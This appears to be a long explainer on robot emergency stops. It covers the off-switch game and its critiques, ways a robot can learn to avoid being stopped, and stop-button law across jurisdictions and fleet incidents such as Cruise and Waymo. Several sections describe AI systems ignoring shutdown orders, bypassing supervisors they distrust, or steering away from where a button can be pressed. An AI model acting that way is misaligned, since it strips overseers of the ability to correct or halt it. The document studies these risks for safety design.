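| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

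In the first row, a robot with an unreliable owner switches itself off, which is harmless here. In the other two rows, the robot throws the papers away without asking. The danger therefore arises when a robot is confident but wrong and has reason to distrust its supervisor.

Real supervisors can be unreliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a simulated robot learned under the supervision of eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely. Their corrections were better than the robot's own actions in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. Picking a better movement is harder than deciding whether to stop, so these figures don't give the error rate for a stop button. But if a robot used them to estimate e, it would get 0.30 to 0.48, far too high for it to defer at 90% confidence.

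The kind of mistake the owner makes also matters. If the owner forbids a good action with probability f and allows a bad one with probability m, deferring in the second row yields 9 − 9f − 2m. An owner who never stops anything has f = 0 and m = 1, which gives 7, the same as acting. Bypassing the owner can therefore be better only if the owner sometimes stops good actions. In this model, people who press the button for no reason are a bigger problem than the hesitant bystanders of the previous section.

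Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. They also warn against simply making robots less confident. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that is too unsure isn't much use because it keeps asking about things it could safely do.

### Objections to the game

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that even a very small chance of a misleading answer can make a machine stop deferring to its user. In one example, an assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking at once. The assistant might also listen to the answer and then ignore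 it, since it can want the information without accepting the user's decision.

One could reply that the robot is right to ignore unreliable people. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can do better than one that obeys literally. The paper still suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. Neth answers that this makes safety depend on the robot's starting probabilities. These are presumably as hard to get right as the reward, and the game was supposed to make such precision unnecessary.

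The reply also suits ordinary orders better than emergency stops. A robot may reasonably ask whether its owner really wants the papers thrown away. But an emergency stop must override the robot's other functions, and it no longer does so if the robot weighs whether to obey. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) accordingly models a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the robot's task.

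Even a human who never makes mistakes may know less than the robot. A delivery robot with cameras on every side, for example, will often have seen something that a passer-by hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that knows which version of a computer system some file-deletion code works with, while its user knows only which version is running. If the assistant always waits for approval, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the older, less risky kind of code without asking and waits only with the newer kind, the average payoff is 1.75. Giving the human more information can even mean that the assistant does best by deferring less.

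Garber and colleagues also assume that a robot loses nothing by asking. That may be nearly true when the robot is dealing with a pile of papers, but a care robot that has to catch a falling patient can't wait for an answer.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the objection that matters most for engineering. CIRL is the theory behind the off-switch game. Carey supposes a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the robot's reward. In half of those cases, the robot takes an action that leaves the human 50 worse off, and it ignores orders to shut down because the action scores very well under the faulty reward. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, and the human can gain at most 2, so on average the human loses by using the robot. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants doesn't help, because the possibilities it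 considers don't include the mistake.

### What a hardware stop settles

Carey then gives the robot a hard-coded shutdown that overrides its choice. The human can now achieve an average of 0.9, even with the faulty reward. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. Robots with a separate safety circuit already have something close to this, and the circuit works regardless of what the robot has learned or how confident it is.

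The circuit can't make the robot stay where someone can press the button. In another version of Carey's game, the robot can take a route that avoids the state where the shutdown works, and the human again faces a losing bet. A physical robot might do something similar by parking with its button against a wall or hurrying through places where people tend to stop it. An inspector who tested only the relay would find nothing wrong. Arnold and Scheutz also objected that some of the harm may happen before anyone presses the button.

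Developers could test whether being stopped teaches a robot the wrong lesson by training two copies, one with stops and one without, and comparing how close each passes to people and how long its button stays within their reach. If the copy trained with stops spends less time near people, the developers would still have to find out whether it has become more careful or just harder to stop.

A humanoid falls if its power is cut, so even its emergency stop may depend on learning. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a stopping behaviour that takes over after the stop command, and a way to estimate whether the robot can still stop safely. Developers train the behaviour once for each type of robot, using stops at random moments, and it receives no information about the robot's task. It should therefore learn little from that task, but engineers can't test it in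 every possible state the way they can test a relay.

### Robots run by language models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), developers typically train these models to predict the next action, using large collections of demonstrations. At this stage there is no reward to lose, so the warehouse problem doesn't arise in its original form. If the developers don't update the model after selling the robot, stopping the robot can't change the model's training, though a robot that remembers past events might still act on the memory of being stopped.

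A robot trained by imitation can learn a similar lesson from the way its training data is selected. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips across a busy square and 100 along an empty alley, and people stop it on 40 of the trips across the square. If the developers discard the interrupted trips as failures, 60 of the remaining 160 cross the square, or 37.5%. A model that copies these proportions will choose the alley more often, and if its own trips are stopped at the same rate and filtered the same way, only about 26% of the next training set will cross the square. Orseau and Armstrong warned in 2016 that removing interrupted episodes was likely to introduce a bias. Keeping the trips and labelling the stops would avoid this.

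Later training can reintroduce reward. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists reinforcement learning from deployment among the ways to improve these models for a particular robot or task. Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train large neural networks, directly adjust the model to favour actions that brought more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these methods, along with standard Sarsa, as not safely interruptible unless modified. The warehouse example is therefore most relevant to a robot that keeps learning this way while it works among people.

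A low intervention rate is therefore an ambiguous sign of progress. *BEE* (2026) treats human corrections as evidence of how far the robot may depart from what a person would do. It reports the lowest intervention rate of the methods it compares on three real tasks, and an average score of 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. The high score makes the low intervention rate encouraging, because a robot that had only learned to avoid corrections would not do the tasks so well.

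The off-switch game is a weaker guide to these robots. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected benefit. The thresholds in the table therefore don't predict when such a robot would accept a stop. Some current language models have acted against a shutdown in some tests, but Thorstad (2026) considers this evidence too limited for broad conclusions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

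Developers can also train these models to stop well. A robot that simply abandons a task may drop what it is holding, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, taught a model to hold the arm still and control the gripper when it was partway through a forbidden task. In their tests, the robot completed the forbidden task only 1.3% of the time after the new behaviour took over, and they recorded no physical incidents. This training could make a stop gentler, but a 1.3% failure rate is far too high for the emergency stop, which still needs its own circuit.

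## What does the law already require?

The European Union has required emergency stops on most machines for decades, and many robots count as machines. A red-button requirement there would mainly affect robots and movements that machinery law doesn't cover. Compulsory stops date back to at least 1893, when, Perez notes, the United States Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed.

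### The European emergency-stop clause

As of December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs machines sold in the EU. The Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*. A directive takes effect through laws that each member state passes, whereas a regulation applies directly. The emergency-stop clause is almost the same in both.

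Under that clause, a machine must have at least one emergency stop device that lets people avert present or impending danger. The control must be easy to recognise and see, and quick to reach. As under ISO 13850, it must work in every operating mode, and the stop must last until someone deliberately ends it. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once the stop command has been given. A learning machine must also be unable to change its own settings in ways that lead to danger.

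European law requires an emergency stop device to stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger or allow "safeguard movements". A humanoid that kneels before it switches off fits this wording well, but toppling onto the person who pressed the button would arguably breach it. The law is therefore already more demanding than a rule that every robot must have an off switch.

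The clause exempts much the same machines as ISO 13850. These are hand-held or hand-guided machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the danger requires. A humanoid's maker might claim an exemption by arguing that a stop only makes the robot fall, but that argument is weaker now that Agility Robotics has built a stop that lets its robot come to rest first.

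The European Union also excludes some classes of machine from the Regulation. It does not cover weapons, machines designed for military or police purposes, or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. Robotaxis are excluded because they are motor vehicles with their own approval rules. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace is too slow to count as a motor vehicle under those rules, so machinery law applies to it.

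The Regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. This exclusion clearly covers a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi, and it might cover a humanoid sold to do housework, since the Regulation does not define a household appliance. If so, the clause would require an emergency stop on a humanoid in a warehouse but not on the same machine in a kitchen with a toddler. Other product-safety law would still apply in the kitchen, but its requirements are more general.

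### Driving and walking

The largest gap for mobile robots is in the European Union's supplementary rules for machines that move around. These rules exempt the travelling function from the section on stopping, including the emergency-stop clause. On a wheeled robot with an arm, the clause therefore covers the arm but not the wheels. A humanoid's walking presumably counts as travelling too.

Other rules apply when a machine travels. A driver, who may ride on the machine, walk beside it or steer it by remote control, must be able to slow and stop it, with an independent backup where safety requires one. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal or detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if a validation signal fails to arrive in time. The robotic rubbish bins in New York needed a watchdog to handle a missing validation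 signal.

Autonomous mobile machinery, which can carry out its own safety functions without an operator's constant involvement, must work in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The manufacturer's risk assessment may require both. A delivery robot can't work in an enclosed zone on a public pavement, so it must detect pedestrians and make a protective stop. But if it mistakes a fallen pedestrian for a kerb, detection has failed, and these rules don't require a stop button that a passer-by could press.

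The EU Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant, to have a function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts, stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not operate while the function is inactive. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the Regulation does not specify when supervision is needed or how a company should staff it. The clause also sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise.

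The law allows the supervisor's commands to work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This makes sense for starting a robot. Read literally, it would also block a stop command after a camera or safety sensor had failed, which is when the supervisor is most likely to need it. The robot's own control system should have stopped it by then, but a technical standard should specify that a remote stop must work even when the supervisor can't see the robot.

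A single member state would struggle to close the gap for passers-by. If a machine complies with the Regulation, member states may not impede its sale or first use on grounds that the Regulation covers. They may make rules to protect people while machines are in use, as long as those rules do not allow a machine to be changed in ways incompatible with the Regulation. France, for example, probably could not ban the sale of delivery robots that lack a button on the body. It might have more success with traffic rules about which robots may use the pavement, because the Regulation does not affect road traffic law.

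### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The emergency-stop clause is less than a page long and doesn't mention the colour red, stop categories or performance levels. Those come from standards such as ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, which are technical documents agreed on by engineers and other interested parties. Manufacturers don't normally have to follow them.

In the EU, a standard gains legal effect when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European version of ISO 13850 has had this status under the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer could still fit a blue button, but would have to show another way that people can clearly identify it. If the standards bodies do not produce a suitable standard, the Commission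 may write common specifications that have the same effect.

Often nobody outside the company checks the button before sale. The manufacturer assesses the machine, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark, unless the machine belongs to a listed category that needs stricter procedures. According to Mahler, outside assessment is compulsory for systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. An ordinary button wired to a relay would not put a robot in that category.

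Humanoid makers will have less help from standards at first. The standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is due around May 2028, about 16 months after the Regulation takes effect. Until then, makers will have to argue that their robots comply with general phrases such as "without creating additional risks".

### The AI Act's stop button

The existing provision closest to the red-button proposal is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which Perez quotes. It requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must build this in, and the organisation that uses it must assign the overseer. Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state or give any public authority power over the button. A "similar procedure" also doesn't have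 to be a physical control that a stranger could find.

The article applies only to high-risk systems, and Mahler describes two ways a robot can contain one. Some software is high-risk because of its use, which may include software for migration control, whether it runs on a robot or a laptop. AI can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Mahler's example is an emergency stop device that uses machine learning.

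If a delivery robot plans its route with AI but relies on conventional scanners and relays for safety, its AI probably isn't high-risk on product-safety grounds. The robot can therefore fall outside the article that requires a stop button because it has the separate safety circuit that makes an emergency stop reliable. It is less clear whether a pedestrian detector counts as self-evolving if its training ended before the robot was sold.

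The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed how the European Union's AI Act relates to machinery law. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes how the dispute over industrial products nearly derailed the negotiations. The European Parliament argued that existing laws already heavily regulated machinery, toys, connected devices and medical devices and wanted to exempt them, but the final text moved only machinery.

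The AI Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the requirements for high-risk AI apply directly. For those in Section B, only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and any other requirements must come from the product's own law. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, explains that in principle a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The move also means that Article 14 will not apply directly to a robot that is high-risk only because it is machinery. Mahler's 2024 account, in which both laws applied to such a robot, is out of date on this point.

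The stop-button requirement should return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council of member states can still block the Commission's text. If the Commission puts the new stop requirement in the section on stopping, the exemption for travel might keep it from applying to a robot's wheels. A separate requirement would avoid that, though the power to stop the robot would still belong to an assigned overseer, not a passer-by.

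Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to AI that is high-risk because of its use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices and toys. A surgical robot could therefore come under Article 14 directly. Before the Omnibus, the general starting date was 2 August 2026.

If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2032 that has never had to meet Article 14, although the law on medical devices would still govern its safety.

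### Pavement robots in Japan and the United States

Japan has a more direct rule for delivery robots. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has allowed remotely operated small vehicles on pavements at up to 6 kilometres per hour, if the operator notifies the local public safety commission in advance. The legal definition of such a vehicle includes an emergency stop device, so a robot without one doesn't qualify.

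This law comes close to requiring a red button for one type of robot, and it succeeds partly because it is narrow. A small wheeled machine at walking pace can usually stop without falling over, so the law does not have to deal with kneeling humanoids or half-lifted patients. The delivery robot from earlier sections, which travels at 1.5 metres per second (5.4 kilometres per hour), would be just within the speed limit.

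No federal law in the United States requires every robot to have an emergency stop. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, has no standard specific to robots, but it has older rules on particular machines. For example, some mechanical presses must have a red stop control, and emergency stop buttons on machinery must be red. For other hazards, OSHA can rely on an employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised dangers likely to cause death or serious injury.

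The American version of ISO 10218 is a voluntary standard, but an inspector can cite it as evidence that the industry recognised a danger and knew how to reduce it. An employer whose factory robot has no emergency stop would struggle to rebut that evidence. The duty protects employees, so it does little for someone a robot knocks over in the street.

Many states have passed laws on "personal delivery devices", starting with Virginia in 2017. These laws typically require brakes that can bring the robot to a controlled stop, and an operator who can monitor or control it. A robot can meet these requirements without a stop button on its body that a bystander could press.

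### Shutdown by order

Under Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez analyses, the minister for science and technology may list emergency shutdown among the minimum protective measures for AI and similar technology, and may recommend that developers and providers adopt it. The head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to.

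The Korean act therefore makes it compulsory to use a shutdown function when an agency asks, but only recommends building one. A company whose robot has no such function might cite that as good cause for not complying. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government and has no dedicated organisation behind it. The power is also no help in the few seconds after a robot hits someone. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

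Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and authorities can also require a suspension. Perez thinks it assigns the duty to stop a system more completely than any other national law in the survey, but it can't protect the first victim because these duties apply only after an incident.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply to AI developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue. According to Perez, these developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined type of incident.

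The bill would affect a robot only if the robot depended on one of those models. Suppose a care robot is holding a patient when the developer is ordered to stop the model that controls the robot's movements over a network. The robot would get no new instructions, and what happened to the patient would depend on the robot's own safety system. The bill requires developers to preserve the model and its operating data after a stop, but Perez finds that the bill doesn't set out the sequence in which to apply its measures.

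### China's proposal for humanoids

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced it would seek public comment on a proposal for a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times (2026) reports that China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, so even a small clause could affect a large share of the world's supply. Under Chinese law, nobody may make, import or sell a product that breaches a mandatory standard, so such a standard can be as binding as the EU's Machinery Regulation.

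The proposal's one-touch control would turn off a robot's emotional mode, so it is not an emergency stop. Global Times lists other measures, including explicit consent to intimate physical contact and a tamper-proof identifier for each robot, but doesn't mention a control that halts the robot's movement.

China has adopted ISO 13850, a standard on halting motion, as GB/T 16754. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. The government could make it binding by citing it in a mandatory rule, and an ethics standard that already requires a one-touch control would be a convenient place to do so.

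China's binding rules on human-like interactive AI services took effect in July 2026. Perez reports that a provider who discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the relevant records. If a companion robot used such a service, limiting it or shutting it down might end the robot's conversation without stopping its arms and legs.

### Forty AI instruments

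Perez looked for provisions on stopping in forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. They include statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding requirement: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

Not all seven laws could help someone whom a robot is hurting. California's act qualifies because it requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU's AI Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others provide for stopping a service or a particular use of it.

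Perez finds that none of the forty fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, and when the system may run again. This is a serious gap for software agents whose program, model and tools belong to different companies. For robots, the survey makes the gap look worse than it is, because it leaves out laws on existing activities to which AI has been added and does not cover machinery law.

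The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that the stop controls on machines designed to work together can also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. After an emergency stop, someone must release the emergency stop device before the machine can restart. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires that software-based safety systems can record data about their safety decisions and that this data is kept for a year.

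These answers suit a production line better than a fleet on public streets. Two delivery robots that share a software fault aren't designed to work together, so stopping one doesn't have to stop the other. No one has to find out why the button was pressed before it is released. The recorded data is meant only to show authorities that the machine complies. Mahler notes that the data could also help determine who is accountable for an accident, but that access to it could be a problem.

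Of the main rules compared in the table, only the European emergency-stop clause and the Japanese rule clearly call for a control on the machine that a bystander might be able to use.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Robots covered | What must be stoppable | By whom | Into what state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, emergency-stop clause | Most machines, but not cars or household appliances | Hazardous processes other than travel | Anyone who can reach the control | Stopped as quickly as possible without additional risks |
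| EU, autonomous mobile machinery, from 20 January 2027 | Robots that travel without an operator's constant involvement | The whole machine | A remote supervisor, where relevant | A safe position and safe state |
| EU, AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Robots with high-risk AI, unless it is high-risk only as machinery | The AI system | An assigned overseer | A safe state, which the Act doesn't define |
| Japan, Road Traffic Act | Remotely operated small vehicles, up to 6 km/h | The vehicle | The operator or someone beside it | Stationary |
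| Korea, informatization act | No specific type; covers AI technology and services | The technology or service | Developers, providers or users, when an agency requires it | Not specified |
| US, federal workplace rules | No specific type; covers workplace hazards | Depends on the machine | Usually workers | Depends on the machine |
| US, typical state delivery-robot law | Delivery robots on pavements | Travel | The robot or its operator | A controlled stop |
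| US, AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | None directly; covers large AI developers | Models and access to them | The developer, including on a federal order | Shut down, with the model and data preserved |
| Vietnam, AI law | Robots with AI involved in a serious incident | The AI system | Developers and providers, including when authorities require it | Suspended or recalled |
| China, proposed ethics standard | Humanoids | The emotional mode | The user | Emotional mode off; the robot may keep moving |

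## Who should be able to stop a robot or a fleet, and on what evidence?

Machinery law requires a stop on most robots, but it barely covers decisions that affect more than one machine. Suppose a delivery robot knocks somebody over, mistakes them for a kerb and keeps pushing until a shopkeeper runs out and presses its stop button. That ends the danger on that pavement, but someone must now decide whether to halt the 999 other robots running the same software, and the shopkeeper's account may be the first evidence they get.

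### Four dimensions of stopping

Perez analyses arrangements for stopping machines along four dimensions. Technical affordances are what people can interrupt, from where, how fast and with what side effects. Interruption authority is who may order a stop, under what conditions and over whose objections. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop. Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts when people initiate, confirm or dispute a stop.

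Anyone may stop an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. An oil refinery needs trained operators who shut it down in a fixed order, because a sudden halt can cause a toxic release. On a railway, passengers, drivers and controllers share the power to stop a train, because a stopped train affects the trains behind it. A delivery robot is like the escalator, a care robot holding a patient is more like the refinery, and a fleet of robotaxis is much like the railway.

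California's refinery rules, written after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A robot fleet could divide these roles in a similar way. A shopkeeper could press a button to stop the robot in front of them, which would also alert someone who can see the other 999 robots in the fleet.

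| Who | What they can see | How fast they can act | How they could misuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The robot and the person in front of it, but not its task or the rest of the fleet | Seconds, if they press at all | Press as a prank, or to hold a robot still and rob it |
| Operator | Cameras, alerts and logs from its own robots | Seconds for one robot, longer if many need help at once | Keep robots running, or restart them early, to save money |
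| Manufacturer | Fault reports and software history for every robot it made | Minutes to send a command, weeks to find a cause | Play down a defect, or disable robots to win a dispute with their owners |
| Regulator | Accidents across companies, mostly as the companies report them | Days to weeks | Stop robots for political reasons, or to favour a competitor |

A wrongful stop, one made without sufficient cause, can injure people or cause loss. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. London's railway byelaws make such misuse an offence. Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. For robots, too,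 fining misuse seems better than leaving the buttons unpublicised, though it may be hard to find out who pressed a button that anyone can reach. A robot's cameras could record the press, with some loss of privacy for everyone else on the street.

Bystanders also need to know that someone has received their alarm. On modern British trains, an alarm used between stations sends a message to the driver instead of applying the brakes, so the train can continue to a safer place. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled an Underground carriage and passengers used the alarm. It worked as designed, but they saw no response, and about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Someone who presses a delivery robot's stop button can see it stop, but a robotaxi passenger whose button only calls a control room needs a human reply.

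In almost every AI law and policy that Perez surveyed, only the regulated company's knowledge can lead to a stop, not a bystander's. The EU's AI Act requires a business that uses a high-risk system to report a serious incident first to the supplier and then to the authorities. Perez proposes that both be told at the same time. This would help a regulator judge whether the supplier's later account is complete.

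### A threshold for stopping

The earlier test, which weighs the probability p of an accident and its harm H against the harm of stopping, can count money too. If C is the full cost of a stop, including lost work and any harm it does, stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If a stop costs $500 and an injury costs $1,000,000, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of injury exceeds 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.05%, or one in 2,000. At that threshold, 1,999 of every 2,000 stops would prove unnecessary. A rule that punished people for every needless stop would deter almost all the stops worth making. A fairer rule would call a stop wrongful only if the person lacked good reason for it at the time.

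Putting a price on an injury is contentious, but the price matters less than who bears the loss. The company pays the $500 cost of a stop, while the pedestrian suffers the injury. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm would not stop until the risk reached 0.5%, ten times the proper threshold. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

Fleet size by itself makes no difference. For N robots, the test becomes

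p × H × N > C × N

and N cancels out. Halting 1,000 robots costs $500,000, but 1,000 running robots also put a thousand times as much at risk, so the threshold stays at 0.05% per robot.

What can change the decision is evidence of a defect that all the robots share. Suppose engineers had thought there was a 1% chance that last night's update made the robots mistake fallen people for kerbs. With the defect, a robot makes this mistake in half of its encounters with a fallen person, and without it in one in 1,000. Each robot meets a fallen person about once in 500 days. Before the accident, the risk of such an injury was about 0.0012% per robot per day, far below the threshold. After it, the probability of the defect is

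0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

so the daily risk from each robot rises to about 0.83 × 0.5 / 500 ≈ 0.083%. If keeping a robot idle costs $500 a day, the operator should now halt all 1,000, even though 999 of them have done nothing wrong.

The operator's logs could reverse that conclusion. Each logged case in which another robot with the same update met a fallen person and stopped properly makes the defect less likely. Three such cases would lower the risk to about 0.039%, back under the threshold. An operator who can search the logs within an hour may therefore need only a short halt.

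The decision can also change because halting many robots at once may do harm that halting one would not. C is then no longer the same for each robot, and the threshold rises with the number stopped.

### California suspends Cruise

After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the evidence pointed to a defect shared across the fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) reports the defect in 100% of the company's driverless systems. Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal regulator, NHTSA, on 3 October, but the DMV did not suspend the company's permits for driverless operation until 24 October.

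California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds under state regulations for suspending Cruise's driverless permits. The department judged the cars unsafe for public operation, found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, considered its testing an unreasonable risk, and concluded that safety required an immediate suspension. The order took effect at once and had no end date. Cruise could apply to have the permits reinstated only after the department was satisfied that it had met the requirements. It could still test cars with a safety driver inside.

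The DMV had already tried a milder measure. In August it halved Cruise's limit of 300 driverless cars in San Francisco after one struck a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). The company's disclosures seem to have mattered in October, when the DMV said that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of that month's collision (KQED, 2023). A regulator that can't trust the company's account can't estimate p, so withholding evidence is itself a reason to stop a fleet.

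Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations. On 26 October it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it paused its driverless fleet. At $1,000,000 per injury, that risk costs 1 to 10 cents per mile, a small fraction of a taxi fare. The defect alone might not have justified a long halt. But the DMV had ordered a halt two days before Cruise made this estimate, and the estimate came from a company the DMV had just accused of misrepresentation. When a regulator halts a fleet mainly because it doesn't know the risk, someone should review the halt as the evidence improves, and that review is easy to put off if the order has no end date.

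Cruise installed its corrected software first in its supervised test fleet and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) dates the restart of supervised operations to 14 May 2024, so supervised driving must also have stopped at some point after the first recall.

NHTSA had meanwhile opened its own investigation after two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The city had less power than either regulator. Two state agencies shared jurisdiction over the cars, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). The city had asked one of them, the Public Utilities Commission, to impose safety requirements before allowing more robotaxis.

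### Recalls, groundings and the way back

A recall obliges a company to correct a defect, but it doesn't always stop the machines. Perez notes that a federal recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023, over a steering-assistance feature, was carried out through a software update, and every car stayed on the road. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 because they risked driving into construction zones. Several had already driven past closed ramps into them. If a defect is dangerous enough to justify a halt, the regulator has to order the halt as well as the repair.

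After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The American order relied on preliminary evidence and took effect immediately, before investigators had determined the cause, but it let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing. A robot fleet needs a similar allowance, since a care robot shouldn't stop while it is holding a patient up.

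Before each 737 MAX could fly again, its operator had to make the corrections regulators had specified. The order set no date for the return to service, and the return did not depend on completing the accident investigations, which can take years. For robots, this suggests a restart condition that an inspector can check on every unit, such as a software version that has passed a named test. It would be much harder to check whether the company had regained regulators' confidence.

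Regulators don't always have such direct powers. Perez explains that an American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. A humanoid in an American warehouse may therefore be harder for the government to stop than a robotaxi in California. Workers, though, may refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them.

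### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a junction where drivers take turns. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that many instead stopped and waited for remote staff, who were overloaded. Nobody had ordered a fleet stop, but many cars stopping individually had much the same effect. Fortune (2025) describes some that stopped in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to swerve round them.

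Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the blackout area, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

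Three obstructions in 1,593 stops is about 0.19%. If each did as much harm as a $1,000,000 injury, they would add about $1,900 to the average cost of a stop. In the earlier example, C would then be about $2,400 and the threshold about 0.24%, nearly five times as high. The assumed harm is probably too high, and few days are as chaotic as a citywide blackout. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire, when ambulances would be needed most. Robots parked at the edge of a pavement would add far less to the cost of a stop.

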